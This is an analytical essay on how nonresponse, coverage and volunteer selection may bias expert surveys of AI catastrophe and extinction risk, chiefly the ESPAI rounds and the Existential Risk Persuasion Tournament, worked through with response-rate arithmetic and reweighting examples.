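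The survey asked people whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Among those who took a side, 36% agreed, at least weakly. This share can't be converted into a probability like the ESPAI's medians, because "plausible" has no fixed numerical meaning. One person might call a 1% risk plausible, and another might use the word only for risks of 20% or more. Some participants also objected that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement.

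The makeup of the sample could still have shifted the 36%. Agreement was 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field and 46% among women, who made up 25% of participants. Agreement among participants who weren't women must have been about 33%, so a sample that was half women would have given about 39%, a modest change. The actual share of women was roughly in line with the ACL's statistics.

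The effect of the shortage of researchers from Asia is harder to assess, because the paper doesn't break down responses to the catastrophe statement by region. It does so for another disputed statement, that a language model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. If opinions on catastrophe vary as much by region, an excess of Americans could have moved the result by far more than the gender balance did.

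### The people outside the list

The ESPAI's list leaves out at least four groups who might count as "AI experts": company staff who don't publish, researchers in governance and the social sciences, people who publish at AI ethics venues, and technical researchers who published nothing that year.

The effect of leaving people out follows the same bookkeeping as nonresponse. If the list covers a share c of the target population, then:

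coverage bias = (1 − c) × (mean of people on the list − mean of people left out)

The 2023 mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%. If the experts left off the list make up a third of all experts and their mean is 3%, the mean for all experts is 7%. If their mean is 21%, the mean for all experts is 13%. The share left off depends on who counts as an expert, and the surveys offer only indirect evidence about these people's views.

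**Company staff.** In another paper on the 2019 survey, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that their list may give too little weight to product-focused researchers in industry. In the 2023 ESPAI, participants in industry and academia gave the same median, 5%, both for an extremely bad outcome and for extinction. This is mildly reassuring, but those industry participants had all published. Staff who don't publish may work on systems that outsiders can't examine, which could make them more worried or less. People who fear the technology may also avoid such jobs, or take them in the hope of making it safer. Academics and people in industry do differ on some questions. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics thought that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry.

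**Governance and social science.** A political scientist who studies AI is invited to ESPAI only after co-writing a paper at one of the six venues. The closest evidence on how governance researchers would answer comes from participants who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue. Grace and colleagues report a median extinction probability of 9% for them, compared with 5% for people who had thought about it little or very little. Governance researchers think about the consequences of AI for a living, so they might resemble the first group. However, that group may have thought more about the issue because they were already worried. Someone who studies how governments respond to dangers might also be more confident that they will respond in time, or much less confident.

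**Ethics venues.** The NLP survey and the ESPAI give no good basis for guessing whether including AI ethics researchers would raise or lower the estimates. Some of these researchers see talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that AI already causes, so they might give lower estimates. But in the NLP survey, women and minority researchers worried more about catastrophe, and Michael and colleagues suggest this is because existing technology has disproportionately harmed these groups. If so, concern about present harms may go together with concern about future ones. The ESPAI's female participants, however, expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. Neither result comes from a sample of ethics researchers.

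The 2023 survey went out in October to people who had published in 2022. It missed researchers who had papers in 2021 and 2023 but none in 2022, and everyone whose first paper at these venues came out in 2023. Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence about the first group. In 2019 they again contacted people who had qualified through papers from 2015, whether or not those people had published at the two conferences since. This group's overall view of HLMI's impact did not differ significantly from that of the 2018 authors. The comparison is small and provides no evidence about newcomers, and everyone in the older group had already chosen to answer one survey on the subject. The NLP survey's rule of two papers in three years would have kept many researchers with a gap between papers and dropped one-time co-authors, but it would also have excluded newcomers with a single paper.

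## If only one in seven researchers answers, how wrong can the estimate be?

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts had working addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 15,681 of them never answered a question. If those people worry much less about AI than the respondents do, the published median of 5% is too high.

### How many researchers answer?

Low response rates are normal in surveys of AI researchers. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues emailed a random subset of the 2023 ESPAI's list in May 2024 to ask whether AI systems could come to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Only 6.2% of those who received the email answered. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford who offered researchers from NeurIPS and ICML paid interviews about the future of AI, recalled a response rate that was "usually <5%". Katja Grace, who leads the ESPAI, mentions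 a 4% response rate for another large survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, in the *FAQ* she wrote for AI Impacts in 2025 to defend the ESPAI's methods.

| Study | Invitations counted | People who answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
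| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 9,407 | 582 | 6.2% |
| Gates's interviews | not given | not given | usually under 5% |

Dreksler and colleagues sent 10,550 invitations, of which 1,143 bounced. Including the bounced invitations would lower their response rate to 5.5%. Gates's figure is from memory, and an interview requires more of people than a questionnaire does.

The 2023 ESPAI and the 2024 survey drew on the same list of authors, offered $50 and kept the invitation vague, yet the ESPAI's response rate was more than twice as high. The 2024 survey took a median of 30 minutes, against an estimated 16 for the ESPAI, and reached people seven months after many of them had received an earlier survey about AI. Reminders also make a large difference. According to AI Impacts, the response rate in 2022 was 8 to 9% before the reminders went out and about 17% at the end, so roughly half of that year's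 participants answered only after a reminder. A response rate therefore depends heavily on how much the organisers ask of people and how persistently they ask, whatever those people think of the subject.

Grace and colleagues argue that a 15% response rate is typical for a large expert survey. They compare it with a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. Surveys with larger invitation lists had lower rates, and one sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. Hamilton's figures are two decades old, and the comparison shows only that AI Impacts got replies at about the usual rate. The estimate could still be biased, as many surveys with ordinary response rates may be.

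The nonresponse studies that Groves and Peytcheva compiled are more relevant because they measured bias directly. Groves and Peytcheva found a weak link between response rate and bias, so a 15% response rate is poor evidence that the ESPAI's risk figures are wrong.

### How AI Impacts tried to attract all kinds of researchers

AI Impacts didn't want people to decide whether to take the survey based on their views on risk, so its 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no dangers. A franker description might have drawn a very different group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a slightly adapted version of one of the ESPAI's extinction questions, the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The ESPAI's median for the original question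 was 5%. The topic alone can't account for this tenfold gap. As the paper points out, the audience had chosen to attend, but it also came from a different population, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later.

The ESPAI only partly disguised its connection to AI risk. The emails named some of the organisers and their institutions, and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, which had been widely covered in the press. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages don't put extinction risk up front and that few people worldwide would recognise the names. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, since they often know about the survey and like it. A handful wrote in to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation.

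The organisers also tried to get everyone on the list to respond. They announced the survey by email in early October 2023, invited questions, and discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back. They sent the main group its invitation on 15 October and reminders on 17, 20, 22 and 23 October, then closed the survey on 24 October.

AI Impacts decided to pay respondents after running an experiment. It put the 20,066 addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 and nothing to the next 1,003. After four days the paid group had responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered $50 to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. Payment could also reduce bias, because it gives people who don't care about the topic a reason to answer, which would weaken the link between opinion and participation.

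Grace and colleagues don't report the response rate for either the group offered money or the group that wasn't. They also don't report whether the two groups' estimates differed, which would have been more useful. If respondents who were offered money had been less worried, that would have suggested that volunteers lean towards worry. The paper also doesn't report whether people who answered the first email gave different estimates from people who answered only after several reminders, a comparison based on the theory that late respondents resemble those who never answer.

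In 2022 Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation. The logos included those of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation closely associated with warnings about extinction from AI. Some invitations had no logo. All the combinations of logos had response rates of 8 to 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more with the listed affiliations, but in no pattern that made sense. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute. AI Impacts says this was not a careful scientific experiment, since Grace was trying to raise the response rate and kept changing other parts of the email too.

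Even a careful version of the trial would not have shown whether the logo changed which researchers answered, because the trial compared only the number of replies. Suppose the MIRI logo attracted fifty worried researchers who would otherwise have ignored the email, and put off fifty sceptics who would otherwise have answered. The response rate would stay the same, but the results would shift towards worry. To detect that, the organisers would have to compare the answers given under each logo.

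### How respondents differed from nonrespondents

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues randomly sampled 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They recorded what they could find in public sources about each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year and whether they worked in industry or academia.

People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The paper's abstract says that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates the differences in the first three figures.

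Correcting for these gaps barely changes the main estimate. The gap is largest for industry, but participants in industry and academia gave the same median for an extremely bad outcome, so giving industry more weight leaves the pooled median at exactly 5%. The same is true for region. On the direct question about extinction, participants who had studied in Asia gave a higher median, so giving them more weight could only raise the estimate.

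Correcting for the lower response rate of senior researchers would barely change the result. Among all participants, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, as did 59.0% of those with at least 1,000 citations. If this highly cited group makes up 30% of the list but responds at 69% of the average rate, it makes up about 21% of respondents. Weighting its answers back up to 30% raises the overall share from 57.8% to 57.9%.

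Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, so their lower response rate probably inflates the estimate. But they made up only around one in ten of either sample. If they were 6.6% of respondents and 10% of nonrespondents, they would be 9.5% of the whole list, so correcting the balance would raise their share by about three points. Even if the proportion of women giving at least 5% were 30 points lower than the proportion of men, this correction would lower the overall figure by less than one point.

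This is good evidence against some simple explanations of the result, such as that worried academics outnumbered relaxed people in industry. But it is a weak test for nonresponse bias in general, because most of the traits that the organisers could look up had no significant association with people's answers. Reweighting by a trait that doesn't predict opinion changes the estimate little, so it can't remove much error. If the industry researchers who answered were more worried than those who didn't, giving their answers more weight would reproduce the error.

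### How far off could the result be?

Without any assumptions about the 85% of researchers who didn't answer, the survey can only show that between about 9% and 94% of the full list would give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the 15% who answered, 57.8% gave at least that chance, which is about 9% of the list (0.15 × 57.8%). The true share is 9% if none of the others would do the same, and about 94% if all of them would.

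With 2,704 answers to this question, the usual margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way. But the two extremes are 85 points apart, because the distance between them always equals the share of people who didn't answer. A survey ten times as large with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

Neither extreme is believable, so the useful question is how strongly opinion would have to affect participation to change the conclusion. Call researchers "worried" if they would give at least 5%, and suppose that they were k times as likely to answer as everyone else. If q is the worried share among respondents and p is the true share on the list, then:

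p = q ÷ (q + k × (1 − q))

With q at 57.8% and an overall response rate of 15%, the formula gives these results:

| Worried researchers' likelihood of answering, compared with others | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 11.8% | 23.7% | 73% |
| Equally likely | 15.0% | 15.0% | 58% |
| 1.37 times as likely | 17.3% | 12.7% | 50% |
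| 1.5 times as likely | 18.2% | 12.1% | 48% |
| Twice as likely | 21.3% | 10.7% | 41% |
| Three times as likely | 27.7% | 9.2% | 31% |

The median is 5% because more than half of respondents gave 5% or more. If fewer than half of all the researchers contacted would have done so, the true median is below 5%. This would be the case if those who would give 5% or more were just 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others, with response rates of 17.3% and 12.7%. Job type probably had a bigger effect than that, since people outside industry seem to have been more than one and a half times as likely to respond as people in it.

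A researcher's job affects participation fairly directly, though, because it affects how much free time they have and how much $50 matters to them. It is less clear how their opinion about extinction would affect it when the invitation doesn't mention the subject. Gates, whose invitation didn't mention AI safety either, thought the low response rate favoured friendly, sociable people who had time, wanted to help or wanted the money. Those qualities have little to do with opinions about extinction. Worried researchers could also have been less inclined to answer, in which case the true share would be above 58%.

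The claim that the typical AI researcher gives at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is therefore fragile, but the claim that many researchers do is much sturdier. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, nearly a third of the people on the list would give at least 5%. The same formula works for the 38% of respondents who gave at least 10%. The true share would be about 23% if such people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, and about 17% if they were three times as likely.

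### The argument on the EA Forum

When AI Impacts posted the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, a commenter called lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had. The commenter also noted that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* asks for response rates above 60% and the *BMJ* for rates above 65%. Hamilton's median response rate of 26% is also well above the 2023 survey's 15%, even though few of the surveys behind that median are likely to have paid participants as well.

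Grace replied that the invitation hadn't revealed the topic that specifically, and asked how lilly knew that most researchers weren't concerned. Lilly's impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, a far smaller and less systematic sample than the ESPAI's. One of them had said that the survey didn't match the views of friends and colleagues in the field. Still, the organisers don't know what the nonrespondents think either, and a critic can point that out without knowing the answer.

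No survey in the response-rate table comes close to the medical journals' thresholds. A threshold of 60% would limit the range between the two extremes to 40 points, which is still too wide to settle what the median researcher thinks. The studies compiled by Groves and Peytcheva also give little reason to think that any particular cut-off separates sound results from unsound ones.

Another commenter estimated how much the result could be biased. Roughly 40% of participants gave at least 10%. If such people were three times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else, their true share would be about 20%. The commenter found a threefold difference implausibly large for a survey presented as being about progress in AI, and thought even a twofold difference would be surprising. The commenter's own guess was about 1.5 times, similar to the largest demographic differences, which would put the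 true share at about 30% or 50%, depending on the direction. This is a judgment about how people behave, made without data on this survey's nonrespondents. But the ratio is the right thing to argue about, because the headline result can be badly wrong only if the ratio is large.

Lilly also proposed inviting 4,000 randomly chosen people and offering them $100 each. If 30% answered, that would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 spent on paying 2,778 participants $50 each. Grace said that AI Impacts had tried $100 in 2022, and "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant, but the thread contains no figures for it.

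Doubling the response rate would still leave a wide range of possible results. If the share of respondents giving at least 5% stayed at 57.8%, the range with no assumptions about non-respondents would be 17% to 87%. A smaller, more intensive survey would be useful mainly because the organisers could see whether the answers change as more reluctant people join. AI Impacts now accepts that it could do more of this, for example by paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

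### People who started and stopped

Grace's defence also relies on how few people quit partway through the survey. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts argues that if the subject of extinction put many researchers off, some of them would probably have quit when they came to it. Since very few did, it would be surprising if many others had stayed away because they expected such questions.

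The few people who dropped out can't have changed the 2023 results much. Even in Grace's worst case, where the least concerned 5% of participants left early and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the second question about extinction, the median would still be 5%. The argument is weaker when extended from people who quit to people who never started. Someone halfway through a 16-minute survey has already done much of the work and has $50 to collect at the end, while someone who hasn't opened the email has done none of it.

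The defence also fits the 2022 round less well. That year only 73% of participants finished, and 559 of the 738 answered the question about HLMI's long-run impact. Of those, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who did not answer would have given less than 10%, the share would fall to 36%, slightly below the 38% of 2023. There is no evidence that they would all have answered this way, but the apparent fall in worry between 2022 and 2023 could partly reflect a change in who finished the survey.

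In 2023, another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction, so AI Impacts considers the possible bias small. In the worst case, all 492 would have given less than 5%. Adding them to the 2,704 people who answered the long-run question would lower the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 49%, so even a group this small could pull the median below 5%. But some of the 492 surely left because they were busy or had opened the link by accident, and some would have given high estimates.

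### Does prior thought settle the question?

One check uses a question about how much participants had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", which the survey described as meaning that the topic was a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the proportion of participants from the AI safety community, because members of that community would very likely choose that answer.

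Dedicated safety researchers, who made up 10.3% of participants, can't have produced the median of 5% by themselves. Suppose that all of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, as 57.8% of all participants did. Without them, the share would be (57.8 − 10.3) ÷ 89.7, or 53%, so the median would still be 5%.

Grace then looks only at participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the issue, meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was also 5%. She argues that someone who has barely considered a subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, and concludes that highly concerned people are not responsible for the median.

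This rules out selection by deep interest but not selection by opinion, because people can have an opinion about AI without having thought much about it. A researcher who vaguely feels that AI will have enormous effects, good or bad, might be a little more willing to open an email about the future of AI progress than a colleague who finds such talk silly. Both could truthfully say that they had thought very little about smarter-than-human machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism doesn't require long reflection either, and someone who expects AI to become very powerful may think that both very bad and very good outcomes are more likely.

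An invented example shows how the check could miss this. Suppose that 45% of all researchers who have thought little about the issue would give at least 5%, and that they are 1.37 times as likely to answer the survey as the other 55%. Then 53% of the respondents who have thought little about the issue will give at least 5%. Their median will be 5%, as Grace found, even though the median for all such researchers is lower.

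The low-thought group is also small. Grace and colleagues count 621 participants who had thought little or very little about the subject and 1,113 who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". If those counts are right, the check uses answers from only about 3% of the people invited, and around four in ten participants already had views of their own on the subject, many more than the 10.3% who called it a particular interest. We cannot tell whether that proportion is unusual without knowing how much nonrespondents have thought about the subject.

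The table that contains these counts should be treated with caution, because some of its other figures can't be right. It shows that 34% of people who had thought little gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 71% of those who had thought a lot. The median for the second group would then be above 10%, but another table in the same appendix gives it as 5%. The figures also don't fit the overall result that 38% of participants gave at least a 10% chance. The two groups would account for nearly all of these participants, about 1,000 people, so fewer than 3% of the remaining 970 or so respondents, who had thought a moderate amount, could have given such an estimate.

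A likely explanation is that two numbers were swapped. For people who had thought a lot, the table gives 41% as the share with a high estimate for an extremely *good* outcome and 71% for an extremely *bad* one. Swapping them gives 41% for a bad outcome, and the two groups combined then come to 38.5%, very close to the overall figure. The medians also fit if "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%". Anyone can check this against the anonymised responses, which Grace and colleagues have made public. Until someone does, the table shouldn't be used to argue that thinking about AI risk doubles the chance of being very worried. The correct figure also affects how much nonresponse could matter, because attracting too many people who had thought about the subject would badly distort the results if the gap is 71% to 34%, but much less if it is 41% to 34%.

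### The 2024 round and the people who gave a reason

AI Impacts ran the ESPAI for a fourth time in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked for newer evidence in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. That October, AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* did not include a 2024 ESPAI in its list of major expert surveys, and took its most recent HLMI date from the 2023 round.

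One result from the 2024 survey is already public. The organisers sent tens of thousands of invitations with a link where people who didn't want to take part could say why, and 12 people did. Two of the 12 said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". AI Impacts suggests from this that people's opinions could explain something like 10% of nonresponse, though Grace thinks even that is unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small.

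The arithmetic supports her if the rate is 10%. Suppose a tenth of the nonrespondents in 2023 refused for such reasons and would all have given less than a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents. The true share giving at least 5% would be 53%, and the median would still be 5%. But two out of 12 is 17%, and at that rate the share falls to 49.6% and the median to just below 5%.

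Twelve replies are too few to distinguish between those two cases. Even if they came from a random sample of nonrespondents, the true proportion with such objections could be from 2% to 48%. The replies almost certainly overstate that proportion, because someone with a principled objection has more reason to click on the link than someone who is busy. "Don't have time" is also hard to interpret, as Grace points out, since someone more worried about AI might have found the time.

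## How did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruit its experts?

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) advertised it, asked colleagues to spread the word, and picked 80 experts from roughly 500 applicants. Because they had no list of experts to start from, they can't say how many ignored the invitation, whereas AI Impacts knows how many researchers didn't respond to its emails.

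Taking part in the tournament required far more work than filling in a questionnaire. It had 59 questions and ran in four stages. Participants forecast alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts to weigh the benefits of research against its dangers, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

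### The call for experts

In the first web form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers promised a longer survey within a couple of weeks. They then posted a fuller call on the Effective Altruism Forum, with a deadline of 13 May 2022. They wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", and told anyone unsure whether they qualified to apply anyway. Applicants had to be able to spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks.

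The XPT's advertised pay was $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who put in 50 hours for the minimum would earn $40 an hour, compared with nearly $190 an hour for the ESPAI, which paid $50 for about 16 minutes. Money alone probably didn't attract many senior AI researchers to the XPT, so interest in the subject must have mattered more.

The call appealed to that interest. It quoted William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, who described taking part as "a very high-impact activity". Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, also recommended the project, while noting that Open Philanthropy had not paid for it. The XPT's organisers needed people to argue about extinction for months, so they could hardly leave it out of the invitation as AI Impacts had. But a researcher who found the subject silly was unlikely to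 see the call or answer it.

Besides using the forum, the organisers contacted organisations working on existential risk, relevant academic departments, and research labs in universities and companies, and advertised through blogs and Twitter, according to the tournament's report. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that the team also asked its professional networks to forward the invitation to experts they knew. The XPT's expert group therefore came partly from these networks and partly from an open call. Karger calls it "in many ways a convenience sample", meaning people who were available and willing, and says it doesn't represent experts in the United States or the world.

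### How the organisers chose from the applicants

Two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history. Where they disagreed, a third decided after a group discussion. The organisers then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise. This screening set a minimum standard, but it could only select from people who had applied, so it could not correct the sample if sceptical AI researchers had stayed away.

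The application form included questions about people's views on existential risk. Researchers could use the answers to compare the applicants who took part with the several hundred who didn't, a comparison few surveys can make. It would show whether the screening favoured worried people, but not whether worried people were more likely to apply.

The organisers also wanted the number of experts in each field to roughly match the number of questions about it. They asked more questions about AI than about climate change, so they took more AI experts. That is sensible for a tournament, but it affects any figure that pools all the experts, such as their median of 6% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. A tournament with the same extinction questions but more climate questions would have had a different mix of experts, and possibly a different median.

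### Who the 80 experts were

The final group had 32 experts in AI, 15 in existential risk generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. It included well-published AI researchers from leading academic and industrial labs, but also graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were perhaps younger on average than people would expect.

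The tournament had 169 participants. Its report gives the number of experts as 80, which matches the total of its figures for the five fields. That leaves 89 superforecasters. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a later post on the results, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, apparently with the two numbers swapped.

In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours (about five weeks of full-time work) in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. More than half of the experts had therefore not spent that much time on the subject of the tournament, but someone can know a great deal about machine learning or viruses without working on how they might end humanity.

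In the same survey, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an EA meetup. If everyone answered, that is about 34 experts and 8 superforecasters. The report says its expert sample drew heavily from the EA community.

Attendance at a meetup is a rough measure of affiliation, however. Someone who went once out of curiosity counts the same as someone who organises the local group, while a researcher whose salary comes from an EA funder doesn't count if they have never been to a meetup. It is also easier to attend in Oxford or San Francisco than in a town with no group. And some people may have become worried about AI at a meetup, while others may have gone because they were already worried. Even so, the gap between 42% and 9% is too wide to be explained by geography or curiosity, and the two groups differed in their ties to the movement.

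### The superforecasters also chose to take part

The XPT's superforecasters were volunteers, as were its experts, although critics of its recruitment mostly discuss the experts. Karger contacted many of the superforecasters personally and also posted on the forum where they discuss new projects. Three told him they didn't want to take part because they didn't think these risks were serious and didn't expect to enjoy forecasting them. The superforecasters' published median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 may therefore be too high to represent superforecasters as a whole.

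Including the three people would have barely changed the median, which was the 45th lowest of the 89 answers. If all three had answered close to zero, the median would have fallen to between the old 43rd and 44th lowest. Superforecasters who felt the same way but didn't reply are a bigger concern, and nobody knows how many there were.

Karger suggests that selection among the experts could have worked in the opposite direction, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. If so, the experts' median is too low, and the true gap between the groups is wider than the published one. Karger has no refusals to cite as evidence of this, as there are for the superforecasters, and isn't very concerned, because the experts' estimates are close to those in earlier studies. That is reassuring only if the earlier studies recruited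 their experts differently, and some of them, like Müller and Bostrom's poll, also relied on people already interested in the subject.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suggested that the tournament may also have selected for experts who were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, perhaps including the idea that humanity could die out this century. The commenter argued that superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby, but that spending a summer on one was an unusual choice for an AI researcher or a virologist. According to an appendix to the report, the experts who signed up can't be taken to represent their fields, but the commenter complained that it included no discussion of how they might differ from their colleagues.

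The commenter suggested testing this by recruiting a third group, such as lecturers and PhD students who work on unrelated subjects and whose time is about as valuable as the experts'. If their estimates were also high, willingness to join would explain part of the gap. The XPT also surveyed the public separately, but answering a few questions online takes less commitment than joining the tournament.

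The organisers may also not have sorted people strictly. One participant, who had found the tournament through the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote afterwards that they were "not an academic, superforecaster, or in any way involved or qualified whatsoever". Another said they believed the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster. These are anecdotes from people who may have misunderstood which group they were in. A few misplaced volunteers would barely change the median forecast of the 89 superforecasters, but they could change that of the 32 AI experts a great deal.

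### Half of the experts dropped out

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, somewhat later and longer than the call had advertised. Over that time, 51% of the 80 experts and 19% of the 89 superforecasters dropped out, leaving about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters.

Participants who lost interest have given mostly practical reasons. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, waiting a week or more for feedback, and sharing a team with a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames". These complaints have no obvious connection to views on AI. But the participant from Astral Codex Ten, who was sceptical about existential risk, asked to withdraw during the second stage after growing tired of rewording the same scepticism for each question. The exercise had felt "a bit like a push poll", a survey designed to plant an opinion. If other sceptics left for that reason,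 the people who stayed would have been more worried on average than those who started.

Karger thinks the dropouts were a big problem for measuring whether debate changes minds, but not for the estimates themselves. Everyone made a first forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's, and the people who stayed hardly changed theirs. Karger also thinks those who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much anyway. This last point is a guess, since nobody observed what they would have done, but the rest of the argument is sound. If forecasts hardly change between June and October, the median will be about the same whether a person's last forecast dates from the first month or the fourth.

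However, this argument addresses only dropout after the tournament began, so it can't correct for selection in who applied. The high dropout rate suggests that this selection was strong. If half of the experts who had wanted to take part found the tournament too demanding, many more had presumably seen the call and decided not to apply.

### What 32 people can support

The groups' median estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were as follows:

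| Group | People in the group | Median |
|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% |
| AI experts | 32 | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 24 | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 89 | 0.38% |

(Karger at one point gives the AI figures in the interview as 6% and 1%, but those are the medians for extinction from all causes.)

The 95% interval around the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%, a twentyfold range. It describes uncertainty about the group's median, not how unsure each expert was. The lower end is still above the superforecasters' 0.38%, which supports the claim that the AI experts were more worried. But the data don't show that they were eight times as worried, because the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 26. The differences among the three groups of experts could easily be chance, since the other two groups' medians, 2% and 4.75%, both lie well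 inside the AI experts' interval, and those groups were smaller still.

A simple way to calculate such an interval is to rank the answers from lowest to highest and count in from both ends. For 32 answers, the 95% interval runs from the 11th lowest to the 22nd lowest. The organisers may have used another method, but the usual ones give similar results. If theirs did, and if all 32 experts answered, then about 11 of them put the risk at 0.49% or less and another 11 put it at 10% or more. About a third of the AI experts would then have given estimates roughly as low as the typical superforecaster's, and another third would have given estimates at least 25 times as high. Few of them may have given an answer close to the 3% used to represent the group.

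That makes the median very sensitive to recruitment, and a group assembled through blogs, forums and forwarded emails could easily have included five different people. If the organisers had replaced five of the more worried AI experts with five people who gave 0.49% or less, the old 11th and 12th answers would have become the middle two, and the median would have been about half a percent. Five replacements in the other direction would have raised it to nearly 10%.

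The interval shows only how far the median might move if someone drew another 32 people at random from the same pool, so it doesn't cover this risk.

On many of the AI questions, only some of the 32 AI experts gave forecasts. Everyone had to answer the main questions about extinction and catastrophe, but each participant got only a random subset of the rest. So few AI experts answered some questions about the pace of AI development that *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses the forecasts of all the experts. An expert forecast about computing costs may therefore include the opinions of people who study nuclear weapons.

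### Does EA recruitment explain the gap?

Comparing the forecasts of experts who had attended an EA meetup with those of experts who hadn't would show how much the two groups differed. The Forecasting Research Institute's published summaries divide the forecasts by field and by skill at predicting other people's answers, but not by meetup attendance. The figures for all the experts together are consistent with a very wide range of differences between the two groups.

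If 42% of the AI experts had attended a meetup, the same share as among all the experts, that would be about 13 of the 32. In the most extreme case, all 13 were in the more worried half. Without them, the median would be the 10th lowest of the original answers, which by the estimate above is at most about half a percent, and nearly the whole gap with the superforecasters would disappear. If the 13 were instead spread evenly from the least worried to the most worried, removing them would not change the median. Removing meetup attendees hardly affects the superforecasters' median in any case, because only about eight of the 89 had been to one.

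Other results from the tournament suggest that the experts did not simply bring the EA movement's opinions with them. The nuclear experts' median forecast for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, which was 7.4 times the superforecasters' median of 0.074%. For AI the ratio was 7.9. Yet people in the EA movement usually consider nuclear war a much smaller threat to humanity's survival than AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is widely read in the movement, put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%, less than a fifth of the nuclear experts' figure for extinction alone. If the experts had simply repeated the movement's opinions, the gap between them and the superforecasters should have been much smaller for nuclear war than for AI.

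That ratio is very uncertain because there were only 12 nuclear experts, and it rules out only one version of the explanation, in which EA ties make people worried about AI in particular. The call may also have attracted people who are pessimistic about risks in general, and they would produce much the same pattern with or without ties to EA. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI did tend to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks as well.

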